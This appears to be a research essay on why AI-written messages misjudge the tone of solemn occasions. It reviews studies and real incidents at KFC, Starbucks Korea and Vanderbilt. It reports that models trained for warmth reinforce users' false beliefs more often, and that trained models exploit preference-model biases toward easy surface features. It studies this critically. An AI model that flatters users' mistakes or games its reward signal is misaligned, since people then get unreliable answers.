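Ignoring the cues isn't neutral either, because a model then falls back on its defaults, as Gemini did with dollars. The cues are more useful as a reason to ask. For 11 November, an assistant could ask which country the customers are in and whether the message should mention Remembrance Day. The owner can answer in a few words, and the assistant doesn't have to guess anyone's religion. The question should name the occasion, because an owner who hasn't noticed it wouldn't see why the country matters.

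Models sometimes ask for more information or decline to answer, but not consistently. With no other context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64 per cent of the questions about which city the user probably lived in. Declining seems sensible here, although Veselovsky and colleagues count it as a failure to answer. Baluta gave Claude an ambiguous request for advice from someone whose hosts had said it would be better not to come. Claude asked for more information all three times in German, but went straight to advice in Italian and Romanian. With three replies per language, this could be chance, but whether an assistant checks before writing about the dead shouldn't depend on the user's language.

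A shop owner who wants three lines for a window will not put up with many questions. When the cues point fairly clearly to one country, an assistant can write the draft and state its assumption in a sentence, for example that the customers are in Britain, where many people observe a silence at 11 a.m. The owner can then correct a wrong guess before any customer reads the message. Kantharuban and colleagues argue for this kind of openness about recommendations.

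## Why generated messages drift towards one tone

An assistant that has worked out the country and the occasion can still write in the wrong tone. Some evidence suggests that models are too cheerful for solemn occasions, but most of it comes from a very small model. Studies of larger models more often find that they write in much the same way whatever the situation, and that their usual tone is sympathetic rather than cheerful.

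### Cheerful replies to people in distress

In *Incongruent Positivity*, Almajed and ALdayel (2025) studied positive replies that don't fit the seriousness of what they answer. They paired each of 745 Reddit posts with its highest-ranked human reply and a reply from Llama 3.2 1B. They classed the 379 posts from forums about grief and stress as severe and the 366 from advice forums as mild.

Two raters labelled each reply, and a reply could have several faults. A dismissive reply brushes the concern aside, for example by telling someone overwhelmed by homework to stop overthinking. A minimising reply plays the feeling down with generic advice, such as telling a burnt-out student that everyone goes through this and that water and walks will help. An unrealistic reply promises that believing in yourself will magically fix everything. Replies with none of these faults got the label "none". For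 the severe posts, the paper reports these figures:

| Label | Model replies (%) | Human replies (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissive | 15.4 | 7.0 |
| Minimising | 33.0 | 26.8 |
| Unrealistic | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 20.0 | 76.1 |
| Total | 68.9 | 110.4 |

These figures can't all be right. Every reply needs at least one label, so neither total should be below 100 per cent. A reply labelled "none" also can't have any other label, but the shares of human replies labelled "none" and "minimising" add up to 102.9 per cent.

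The paper may have swapped its "none" figures for severe and mild posts. It gives 51.0 per cent for the model and 64.2 for people on mild posts, and using those figures for severe posts brings the totals in the table to 99.9 and 98.5. The paper's appendix also gives 64.16 per cent for human replies to severe posts. If the figures were swapped, 51 per cent of the model's replies to severe posts were free of misplaced positivity, compared with 64 per cent of people's, a much smaller gap than the one between 20 and 76. But the swap doesn't make the figures for mild posts add up, so this is still a guess.

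Nothing in the paper contradicts the figures for dismissive replies, which are about 58 of the model's 379 replies and 27 of the human ones. But the raters agreed only fairly well on faults in replies to severe posts, with an average kappa of 0.31, compared with 0.88 for mild ones. The comparison also favours people, because Reddit users had already voted the human replies to the top, while the model had one attempt. Llama 3.2 1B, with about a billion parameters, was also far smaller than the leading assistants of its time.

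People did worse than the model on mild posts, where 57 per cent of human replies were minimising, compared with 19 per cent of the model's. The raters also judged which reply offered more emotional relief, without knowing who had written it. They chose the model's reply for 66 per cent of mild posts. For severe posts, they chose the model's reply only 1.6 per cent of the time and the human reply 50 per cent of the time. The votes on severe posts add up to only 84 per cent, but people would still be well ahead if all the missing votes had gone to the model.

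Almajed and ALdayel then trained two somewhat larger models on replies that showed either strong or weak emotion. The models trained on strong emotion seemed to minimise more. That result deserves little weight, because the program that labelled the new replies had wrongly found minimising in 89 per cent of the test replies that contained none.

The study is therefore modest evidence that one small model sometimes brushed distress aside, even when people had described it openly.

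### The same manner every time

Larger models seem instead to write in a tone that is both formal and empathetic. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* analysed more than 600 emails from a game in which the player is a human resources officer handling awkward situations, such as refusing a new employee a private office. Most of the models' emails had this tone, while people's emails varied much more, and some were informal and blunt. When models rewrote the human emails, they moved them towards the same tone.

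The researchers also asked Qwen 3 30B, a mid-sized model, to rewrite models' emails to be as blunt and informal as possible. It succeeded only after they gave it examples written by people. They then measured perplexity, which is higher for text to which a model assigns lower probability. Blunt, informal emails by people had a perplexity of 39 for Qwen, compared with about 2.5 for similar emails by a model. With examples in the prompt, the perplexity of the human emails fell to 11, so the style was still unusual for the model.

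More variety in tone doesn't always make messages better. Some players wrote curtly because they were annoyed at repeatedly failing the same task, and GPT-4o, as the judge, passed only 23.5 per cent of human attempts, compared with about half of the best models' attempts. All five situations were also delicate, so a formal and sympathetic email was sensible. The study can't show whether the same models would use that tone when writing to customers in Cologne about carnival costumes.

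If they did, they would have the opposite problem from the one Almajed and ALdayel describe. A formal, sympathetic message suits Holocaust Remembrance Day fairly well but would be odd for Singles' Day. Such a model would do no better in the test proposed earlier than one that was always cheerful.

Models don't always make a text more positive when they rewrite it, either. *CLEAR* (2025) used Llama 3.1 to improve argumentative texts and measured their sentiment before and after. Sentiment became more negative by over a fifth in 46 per cent of texts and more positive by over a fifth in 27 per cent. The average hardly changed, and the overall drift was towards neutral. Essays differ from greetings, but a general tendency to make text more cheerful should have appeared here too.

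The clearest evidence of a fixed pattern comes from Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. They divided replies to people seeking support into ten tactics and recorded the order in which the tactics appeared. Most model replies opened like this:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

X is an expression of the writer's own feeling, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". P is a paraphrase of what the person wrote, V is validation of their feelings, E is encouragement, A is advice and I is information. A question mark marks an optional part, and a plus sign means one or more of the tactics in the brackets, in any order. In a typical reply, the writer therefore says sorry, restates the problem, calls the feeling understandable and then gives advice.

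A longer version of the pattern matched 83 to 90 per cent of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, compared with 40 per cent of replies by people with a background in psychology. In a second test, on replies to 1,000 other posts, it matched 60 to 83 per cent of those from newer versions of the models and 6 per cent of those from Reddit users. The first comparison is fairer, because the Reddit users often responded with stories of their own, which the pattern does not include.

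People like the template. In the first comparison, readers rated the models' empathy at 4.1 to 4.2 on average, compared with 3.7 for the human writers. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that readers may not notice the pattern at first but will after several exchanges. A bereaved family could notice much sooner, since they may get dozens of letters in the same week.

But human condolences are also formulaic, and it isn't a failing to use the same few words at a cenotaph every November. Everyday Sociology Blog's *When Is Emotion "Real"?* (2026) points out that greeting cards, funeral etiquette and "I'm so sorry for your loss" belong to a standard emotional language that people already share. Mauss earlier found much the same in Australian funeral cries.

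Models reuse a template that suits a reply to one person who has just described a problem, even when they are writing for a different situation. A message to customers on International Holocaust Remembrance Day has no such person to paraphrase or reassure, and "It's understandable to feel sad today" would presume a feeling that many readers don't have. The message should be about the people who were murdered, but the template leaves them out.

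### Writing about dying and the dead

No published test from 2026 appears to compare current models' condolences, eulogies or tributes with their messages for happy occasions. The closest studies come from medicine, and they don't suggest that models are incapable of serious writing.

*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit, which thirty healthcare professionals rated for empathy. Texts by a model alone and by physicians alone did about equally well, with 42 and 43 per cent of ratings at 4 or higher. When physicians revised a model's draft, the figure was 85 per cent. The study used invented scenarios at a single hospital, and the families of dying patients might have judged the texts differently. Still, it is decent evidence that a model can produce a usable draft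 on a grave subject and that a person who knows the situation can improve it a lot.

Positive wording can also be welcome in serious circumstances. CAPC's *A sentiment based comparison of AI and physician generated empathic statements* summarises a study of statements to cancer patients about their fear of treatment. The model's statements were uniformly positive in sentiment, while those by palliative care physicians were negative, and 72.4 per cent of patients preferred the model's. Words associated with trust and joy correlated most strongly with the patients' preferences. But a patient facing treatment has reason to want hope. The same wording could hurt the family after the patient's death, and a developer who had learned only that patients like positive statements wouldn't know to change it.

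Pursuit's *Don't let AI give your eulogy* acknowledges that people are quite poor at spotting a model's writing in blind tests, but argues that a eulogy isn't a blind test, because the mourners are listening for someone they know. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, 17 per cent of the human replies included a personal experience, and none of the models' replies did. A model has no memories of the dead person, so a user who wants more than a general tribute has to supply some.

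### What preference models reward

Post-training could push models towards one tone through the preference models that score their answers. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested this by collecting answers that had a surface feature, such as exclamation marks, and removing it to make a second version that was otherwise identical. An unbiased preference model should choose each version about half the time.

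| Preference model | Chose exclamation marks (%) | Chose emojis (%) | Chose affirmative tone (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.5 | 86.8 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 77.8 | 97.3 | 85.0 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 72.0 | 26.5 | 21.0 |
| Pairwise-model | 64.3 | 70.5 | 47.8 |
| OffsetBias | 38.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 34.5 | 55.0 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX | 28.5 | 15.0 | 59.5 |

The preference models differ too much to share a single bias towards liveliness. Skywork-Critic would reward a language model for adding exclamation marks and emojis, whereas FsfairX would reward it for leaving them out. People lean slightly towards answers with exclamation marks. In a large set of real conversations, exclamation marks appeared in 18.5 per cent of the answers people preferred and 15.8 per cent of those they rejected.

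A small bias can grow during training. Zhang and colleagues added pairs of answers to a preference model's training data in which the answer with a bulleted list always won. When these pairs made up only 0.7 per cent of the data, the preference model chose lists 77.5 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent. They then used preference models to train a language model, which wrote five answers to each request and learned from the best and worst. It began to use lists and bold text more than before. Adding a list is much easier than improving an answer, so the model learns to raise its score that way first. The experiment covered only lists and bold text, but exclamation marks are just as easy to add.

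Which features a preference model favours also matters for a message on Holocaust Remembrance Day. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, and compared preference models' choices with people's. Across the five features, the preference models' choices differed from the majority human choice in 39.4 per cent of cases. For vagueness and jargon, the choices of the preference models used in training differed more than half the time.

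Vagueness could do more harm to a remembrance message than an exclamation mark, which an editor can delete. "Today we reflect on the challenges of the past and look forward with hope" leaves out who died and who killed them, though it seems inoffensive at first glance. A preference model that rewards such sentences would push messages for every solemn day towards the same mildly hopeful tone. The vagueness test mainly used questions about language technology, so applying its results to remembrance messages is an inference.

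Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the cause in 2,500 human choices used to train the preference models. When only one of two answers had a list or similar structure, people chose the structured one 65.5 per cent of the time. The preference models could have learned from this to favour structure even where people wouldn't.

The researchers reduced the problem by adding pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost, which lowered the preference model's disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Developers could do something similar for solemn days, with pairs in which a sober message beats a cheerful one. They would need as many pairs in which the cheerful message wins on festive days. Otherwise, the preference model might learn to favour sober messages on every occasion.

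### Training for warmth

Developers also deliberately train models to write in a particular manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and rewrote every reply to be warmer while keeping its content. They trained five models on the rewritten pairs, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama. To check that the models had become warmer, they measured whether the models' text was more likely to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said".

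Training models for warmth raised their rate of wrong answers by an average of 7.4 percentage points on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, compared with 6.8 when the same questions came without any personal context. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the warm models were also about 40 per cent more likely to reinforce a user's false belief. In one example, most models said that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, but a warmer one called it fascinating that coughing can sometimes bring relief.

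Further training alone didn't cause the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold replies (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The error rates of these models ranged from 3 points higher than those of the originals to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm also led to more mistakes, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

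None of the questions was about the tone of an occasion, but two implications seem reasonable. First, if a shop owner calls Ashura a fun family festival and asks for a greeting for Shia customers, a warm model might be more likely to accept the mistake and write something cheerful. Second, a warm model writes like a friend, so a Remembrance Day message it wrote for a clothing chain could be presumptuous even if it was entirely sad.

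The method also shows how one tone can spread. It made every reply in the training data warmer, whatever the topic, so the models had no examples of when to hold back. Commercial developers probably use more varied data, but they publish few details.

### Pretraining or post-training

Post-training may not be the only source of the positive lean, because Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found a hint that pretrained models have one too. They asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose sums from 20 pence to £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). In an earlier study with the same task, people had rated gains and losses about equally strongly. Eight of the nine post-trained models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, and the ninth did so for all but the smallest sums. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at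 the very top of the scale but large losses only about halfway down.

The same lean appeared in the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B, where the strength of feeling was 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses. Marks and Vollberg call this result preliminary. It comes from one model and an earlier version of the questions, and they couldn't repeat the test because the provider had withdrawn the model. They suggest that models may pick up the lean from human language, where positive emotion words are more common than negative ones.

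Rating the loss of £12 is very different from writing a message about the loss of a child. The lean also depended on how the researchers asked. When two of the models rated all the sums in one prompt, one no longer showed the lean and the other leaned slightly towards losses. A model might likewise distinguish New Year from 27 January better if it drafted both messages together, though nobody seems to have tried this.

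Post-training can make models more positive or less so. *OptimismBench* (2026) compared eleven pretrained models with their chat versions on how far their forecasts leaned towards good outcomes. Post-training made all four Llama models more optimistic, by 15 to 41 percentage points, and all five Qwen models less optimistic, by 6 to 16 points. The Llama figures are less certain because the pretrained versions gave usable answers only about 60 per cent of the time. Anthropic also found that post-training made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more subdued.

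The largest rise among the Llama models was in Llama 3.2 1B, which Almajed and ALdayel used to generate replies to people in distress. Their results may therefore reflect how Meta trained one small model, and a study of Qwen could have found something quite different. *OptimismBench* also found that smaller models were more optimistic at three of the four companies where it could compare sizes, so today's leading assistants may behave differently from a model with a billion parameters.

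Pretraining may make models slightly positive, but post-training is probably the bigger reason their messages sound alike, because it gives the assistant one usual way of writing. The studies of emails and empathic replies don't settle this, because they didn't compare assistants with their pretrained versions.

Researchers could make that comparison with fairly little effort. They would have the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model each continue the first line of a remembrance notice and of a carnival invitation, then ask people to rate how much each version's two texts differed in tone. If the pretrained version's texts differed more, post-training would be the more likely cause of the uniform tone. If both versions wrote the notice too brightly, pretraining would be at least partly responsible.

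## Automated messages that misjudged solemn events

A few companies and institutions have had to apologise for automated messages they sent at solemn moments. These cases show what happens when such messages reach real mourners, which is hard to learn from tests whose prompts are chosen by researchers. The mistakes arose at different stages of choosing a message, and a current language model would be much less likely to make some of them than others.

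### A word with two meanings

On 5 August 2018, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck the Indonesian island of Lombok. When people wrote on Facebook that they hoped others would survive, the site decorated their posts with balloons and confetti. Bach (2018) explained in *Facebook Apologizes for Algorithm Mishap That Threw Balloons and Confetti* that the cause was the word *selamat*, which can mean "safe" or "congratulations" depending on context. A Facebook program looked for congratulations and responded with a festive animation. The company apologised and switched the feature off locally. Herman Saksono, an Indonesian doctoral student, said he would have expected Facebook to check how people used the word before launching the feature.

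The program misread a single word and did not take the occasion into account. A current language model given the whole post would be very unlikely to make this mistake, because it interprets each word in context and the rest of the post was about an earthquake. The error could still happen if a developer used a word list instead because it was cheaper.

### A pogrom in the marketing calendar

On 9 November 2022, users of KFC's app in Germany got a notification that began "It's memorial day for Kristallnacht!" and then recommended chicken with extra cheese. Kristallnacht is a name for the pogrom of November 1938, when mobs attacked Jewish communities across Germany and Austria and broke the windows of synagogues, homes and shops. Taylor (2022), in *KFC blames bot for chicken promotion*, reported that the company apologised in a second notification about an hour later. KFC said it used "a semiautomated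 content creation process linked to calendars that include national observances". An employee was supposed to approve each message, but staff had not followed the review procedure.

Unlike Facebook's program, KFC's process correctly identified the occasion as a memorial day. But it did not account for the respect due to the victims, or for the fact that a fast-food chain should not send a promotion that day. It probably treated every calendar entry as a reason for an offer. If so, a second column marking the days on which to send nothing would have prevented the message without artificial intelligence.

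There is no evidence that either incident involved a language model. KFC's notification went out three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, although earlier models could already write adverts.

Of the two mistakes, a current model could still make only KFC's. It probably wouldn't if the request named Kristallnacht, but a marketing tool might send a request only for "a notification about our new cheese for 9 November". The model would then have to recall the anniversary unprompted, and models often fail to apply facts from their training in this way. It could also recall the wrong anniversary, because the Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989, which Germans remember with joy.

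### Tank Day

A Starbucks Korea promotion went wrong in a similar way on 18 May 2026, when the company held a "Tank Day" to sell large steel tumblers from a range called SS Tank. The date is the anniversary of the 1980 uprising in Gwangju, which the military government crushed with troops, tanks and helicopters, leaving hundreds dead or injured (Fortune, 2026). The slogan invited customers to thwack the tumbler on the table. Many Koreans took this as a reference to Park Jong-chol, a student activist who died under police torture in 1987. The authorities had falsely claimed that he died after investigators hit the desk with a thwack. Shinsegae, the group that runs Starbucks in South Korea, cancelled the promotion within hours and fired the chief executive.

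According to eNCA's *Starbucks Korea reveals series of mishaps leading to 'Tank Day' campaign*, the company said staff had used AI to develop the campaign. World Coffee Portal's *Starbucks Korea moves to restore trust with new CEO* called the campaign an "AI marketing blunder", which goes further than the evidence. It is unclear what the staff asked the AI to do, or whether it had any role in the date or the slogan.

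The company's own investigation found several human failures. Inside Retail (2026) reports that the e-commerce team settled the name and date on 15 April, partly because online sales are stronger on weekdays. The team added the slogan on 8 May without telling senior management. Seven people approved the promotion, some without opening the attachment that contained the design, and nobody raised a concern about the date.

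Each part of the promotion could seem harmless on its own. Starbucks calls its largest tumblers "tanks", and the Korean word in the slogan, *tak*, is an ordinary word for a thump. If someone had asked a model on 8 May for a catchy line about a heavy cup, without mentioning the launch date, it would have had little reason to think of Gwangju. A model that reviewed the date, name and slogan together would have been much more likely to spot the problem. Researchers could easily test this by giving a model the three parts separately and then together.

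Someone may also have chosen the words deliberately. Financial News (2026) reports that Shinsegae found no proof of intent, but that employees who planned the promotion refused to hand over their phones. Police were still questioning people in June. If the slogan was a deliberate taunt, the case is poor evidence about what a model or its users failed to notice.

Tank Day seems to be the only well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a company said it had used AI for a message that misjudged a day of remembrance. Other mistakes from 2026 look similar but have no confirmed link to AI. *Senator Helen Polley posts ANZAC day video using rapper's song* (Winston, 2026) describes an Australian senator's video of a cenotaph service with an obscene rap song in the background. One viewer guessed that Instagram had added the music automatically, but this is unconfirmed. Ynetnews' *Canadian military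 apologizes for omitting Jews from Holocaust Remembrance Day post* reports on a message about victims from "marginalized groups" that never said the Nazis had set out to exterminate the Jews. The post's tone was grave enough, and its vagueness resembles the kind that preference models tend to reward, but people also write vaguely.

A message can also have a fitting tone and still wrong the dead by misrepresenting what happened to them. The Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), an open letter from memorial and educational institutions, objects to fabricated posts about Nazi crimes. Its example is a generated picture of a supposed scene in the camp that accompanied a Facebook post called "The Blanket of Strangers". CBS News describes images of well-fed prisoners that make the camps look less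 terrible than they were. A test that scored only tone could pass a sad, respectful story about something that never happened.

### The Vanderbilt email

The best-known case in which a language model certainly helped write a message to people in distress is an email from the diversity office of Peabody College, part of Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. The office emailed the college's students in February 2023, three days after a gunman killed three students and injured five others at Michigan State University. The Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023) quotes the email, which called the shootings a reminder of "the importance of taking care of each other". Small print at the bottom identified the text as a paraphrase from ChatGPT.

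The student newspaper, The Vanderbilt Hustler, reported the story in *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023). An associate dean who had signed the email apologised the next day for "poor judgment". She and an assistant dean stepped back from their duties in the office while the college investigated.

The email's tone was broadly suitable. It included a lot of general material about inclusivity, which was a weakness, but students mainly objected to the use of a machine. HuffPost quotes one student, whose sister attended Michigan State, who saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about togetherness. Another told the paper that the office seemed to have written out of obligation rather than care, a remark the South China Morning Post repeats. In its apology, the office said it still believed in the email's message but regretted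 using ChatGPT "in a time of sorrow".

Readers were upset because the senders seemed not to have done the thinking themselves. None of the seven judgements proposed earlier covers this complaint. The office knew what had happened, had standing to write to its own students, and was right to offer sympathy. A blind test of tone could not detect the fault, because the same words would have been acceptable from someone who had worked them out alone.

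### Chatbot apologies and condolences

Some philosophers have a similar objection to chatbots that apologize. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) distinguish a rote apology, such as a bank's recorded message about the wait, from the weightiest kind, which the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology. Smith lists twelve features of a categorical apology, including that the speaker accepts responsibility, has the standing to take the blame, promises to reform and feels sorrow or guilt.

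Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot can apologise only by rote. A sincere apology expresses a first-person attitude, but a chatbot writes "I" because its training text was full of first-person language. They add that even if chatbots had something like beliefs, as some philosophers think, they would still lack the attitudes and social standing that an apology needs. Apologies also repair relationships between parties who can hold each other to account. Chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even when they have made no mistake, and many keep no memory of the conversation. The point about memory is weaker now that more assistants retain earlier chats, but remembering a promise does not make a chatbot answerable for it.

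They also consider whether users could pretend. People can point out a star by saying that it lies above Orion's belt, without believing in the hunter, because the pretence helps them find a real star. Users can likewise learn about the world by treating a chatbot's statements as assertions, but pretending that a chatbot is sorry teaches them only about an imaginary chatbot.

Condolences demand less than apologies because the person offering them need not have done anything wrong, and so has no responsibility to accept or conduct to reform. But they still express sympathy, and "I'm so sorry for your loss" is as much a first-person expression as an apology is. Austin held that an insincere person can still condole, but such a person could have meant the words. Condolences from a friend also suggest that the friend will come to the funeral or check in again in a month. A chatbot's own condolences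 therefore seem nearly as empty as its apologies, though probably less insulting, since the bereaved aren't waiting for it to make amends.

The defence from pretence works slightly better here. Someone whose dog has died may wonder if other people would find their grief excessive. A chatbot's sympathetic reply reflects how people write about dead pets, so it is some evidence that others would understand. Everyday Sociology Blog mentions that Hallmark began selling pet sympathy cards in the 1980s, as more people came to regard pets as family. Seeing those cards on sale offers similar reassurance, even though nobody thinks the cards feel sympathy.

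### Adopting someone else's words

The argument about chatbot apologies concerns a chatbot speaking for itself, whereas a shop owner who asks for a message for 27 January wants to send it in the shop's name. One can reply to the philosophers that people make words their own by adopting them. When a customer chooses and signs a sympathy card, the condolences are the customer's, even though a stranger wrote the verse. Mauss's view that expressions of grief are signs supports this reply, since people can use a sign sincerely without having invented it.

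But signing a message isn't enough to adopt its words. A customer usually reads several cards and rejects the ones that don't fit. Someone who adopts a draft should likewise read it, mean it and be ready to answer for it. Vanderbilt's staff apparently did some of this, since they paraphrased ChatGPT's text and later apologised for using it. The Starbucks approvers who never opened the attachment did not adopt the slogan, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it.

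Michael Breen's Korea Times column *Was the Starbucks Korea 'Tank Day' fiasco caused by AI?* (2026) includes, near the end, the argument that a machine does not mourn or inherit historical trauma. Breen then reveals that ChatGPT wrote that paragraph. This does not weaken the argument, because Breen endorses it and readers can assess it for themselves. The revelation would have done much more damage if the paragraph had expressed grief for the dead of Gwangju.

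AI help need not make a message less personal. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) compared two kinds of AI support for people writing gratitude letters or private reflections. GPT-5.2 then rated how much the writers had disclosed about their feelings, thoughts and circumstances. Letters contained more feeling than reflections, but the kind of support made no significant difference to the overall score. That result is mildly encouraging for people who want help with a condolence letter, though gratitude is usually easier to express than grief, and the study compared one kind of help with another.

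### How people receive machine-written sympathy

Several experiments have tested how people's opinion of a message changes when they learn that a machine wrote it. *The illusion of empathy* (Dorigoni and Giardino, 2025) comes closest to testing condolences. In it, 120 people read about Anna, a woman in hospital who had either just given birth or was dying. Her friend Roberta had sent flowers and a note offering "a warm thought" and hoping that Anna would find strength and love. Participants rated the note from 1 to 5, learned who had really written it, and rated it again.

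| Who wrote the note | Authenticity before | Authenticity after | Respect before | Respect after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roberta | 3.83 | 4.35 | 4.42 | 4.22 |
| A florist | 3.80 | 2.15 | 4.35 | 3.60 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 2.08 | 4.42 | 3.40 |

The florist's note lost almost as much authenticity as ChatGPT's, so the participants mostly seem to have minded that Roberta hadn't written it herself. A 2023 study that ScienceBlog describes similarly found that people thought less of a friend who used AI or another person to help write a message, because the friend had made less effort. These results slightly weaken the comparison with sympathy cards, because people know that a card's verse came from a shop, whereas Anna's note looked like Roberta's own work.

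Respect for the note fell more when ChatGPT had written it than when the florist had, but with only 40 participants per author, the difference could be due to chance. The participants were also judging an invented case that didn't involve them.

In the experiment, everyone read the same note, whether Anna had a new baby or was dying, and rated it about 4.4 out of 5 for respect on average before learning who wrote it. A message can therefore seem respectful because it is vague enough to suit almost any occasion, even if nothing in it shows that its writer knew which one it was for.

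People also think less of machine-written messages on happy occasions. In a study of managers' emails reported by PsyPost, about 40 per cent of participants thought a manager who relied heavily on AI was sincere, compared with over 80 per cent for one who used it lightly. Some participants were particularly disappointed by AI-written congratulations. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers objected in 82 comments that the occasion was unsuitable for AI. One reader would have preferred a few words in the sender's own voice to a letter of encouragement that was about 30 per cent AI-written.

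Not all the evidence agrees. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found no sign that labelling a text message as AI-assisted changed how people perceived it. But most participants were science and engineering students, and people probably expect less of an ordinary text message than of a letter to someone who is dying.

Carney, a marketing newsletter, summarises six experiments, with more than 2,200 people, on sympathy messages from businesses. It says that a message written by AI and signed by a person caused 140.9 per cent more moral disgust than one written and signed by a person. This percentage is hard to interpret without the original scale, and because a person signed both messages, it doesn't show that the signature made things worse. Carney also says that people penalised emotional messages far more than factual ones. If so, a shop could safely use a model to write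 a notice that its tills will stop at eleven, but should be more careful with a letter to an employee's widow.

People often don't know that a model helped write an everyday message. The University of Michigan published a researcher's account of two experiments in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology. Those who knew about the AI thought less of the sender. But most people who were told nothing about the author never considered that it might be AI, even if they used AI for their own writing. Vanderbilt's office got into trouble because the small print of its message disclosed the use of AI. Senders therefore have a reason to hide their use of AI, and a mourner who finds out later may feel deceived as well as neglected.

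None of these experiments asked bereaved people about condolences they had received, or customers about a business's message for a day of remembrance. The penalty could be larger for a family in mourning, or smaller, since someone with many letters to answer may not care who drafted each one.

### Why incidents can't give an error rate

Incidents show that a certain mistake is possible, but not how often it happens. Let N be the number of messages that organisations send about solemn days, p the share that misjudge the tone, and d the chance that such a mistake becomes news. The expected number of news stories is then

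stories = N × p × d.

Suppose automated systems sent a million messages and three of their mistakes became news stories. The error rate could be 3 in 100 if one mistake in 10,000 became news, or 3 in 10,000 if one in 100 did. These figures are invented. Nobody has measured how many messages are sent, how often they are wrong, or what share of the mistakes become news, so the real error rate could be high or low.

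Some mistakes are also more likely to make the news than others. A blunder by KFC or Starbucks gets attention that a village bakery's would not, and a widow who receives a thoughtless letter may tell nobody. A joke on a day of mourning, which causes outrage, is more likely to be reported than a gloomy carnival invitation, which mostly goes unread. A collection of reported incidents would therefore make models seem too cheerful even if they were more often too solemn.

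Counting press reports can overstate the number of incidents. The public AI Incident Database lists 20 reports about the single Vanderbilt email. Records can also be wrong about the cause. *Google AI Push Notification Includes Racial Slur, Prompts Apology* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a Google alert as AI-generated, but Google said that AI was not involved and that its systems had replaced a euphemism on web pages with the slur.

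Companies that review automated messages before sending them could supply much better figures. If KFC kept every draft, rejected or approved, researchers could work out how often the process got a solemn day wrong. They could then run the same calendar through a current language model and compare the results.
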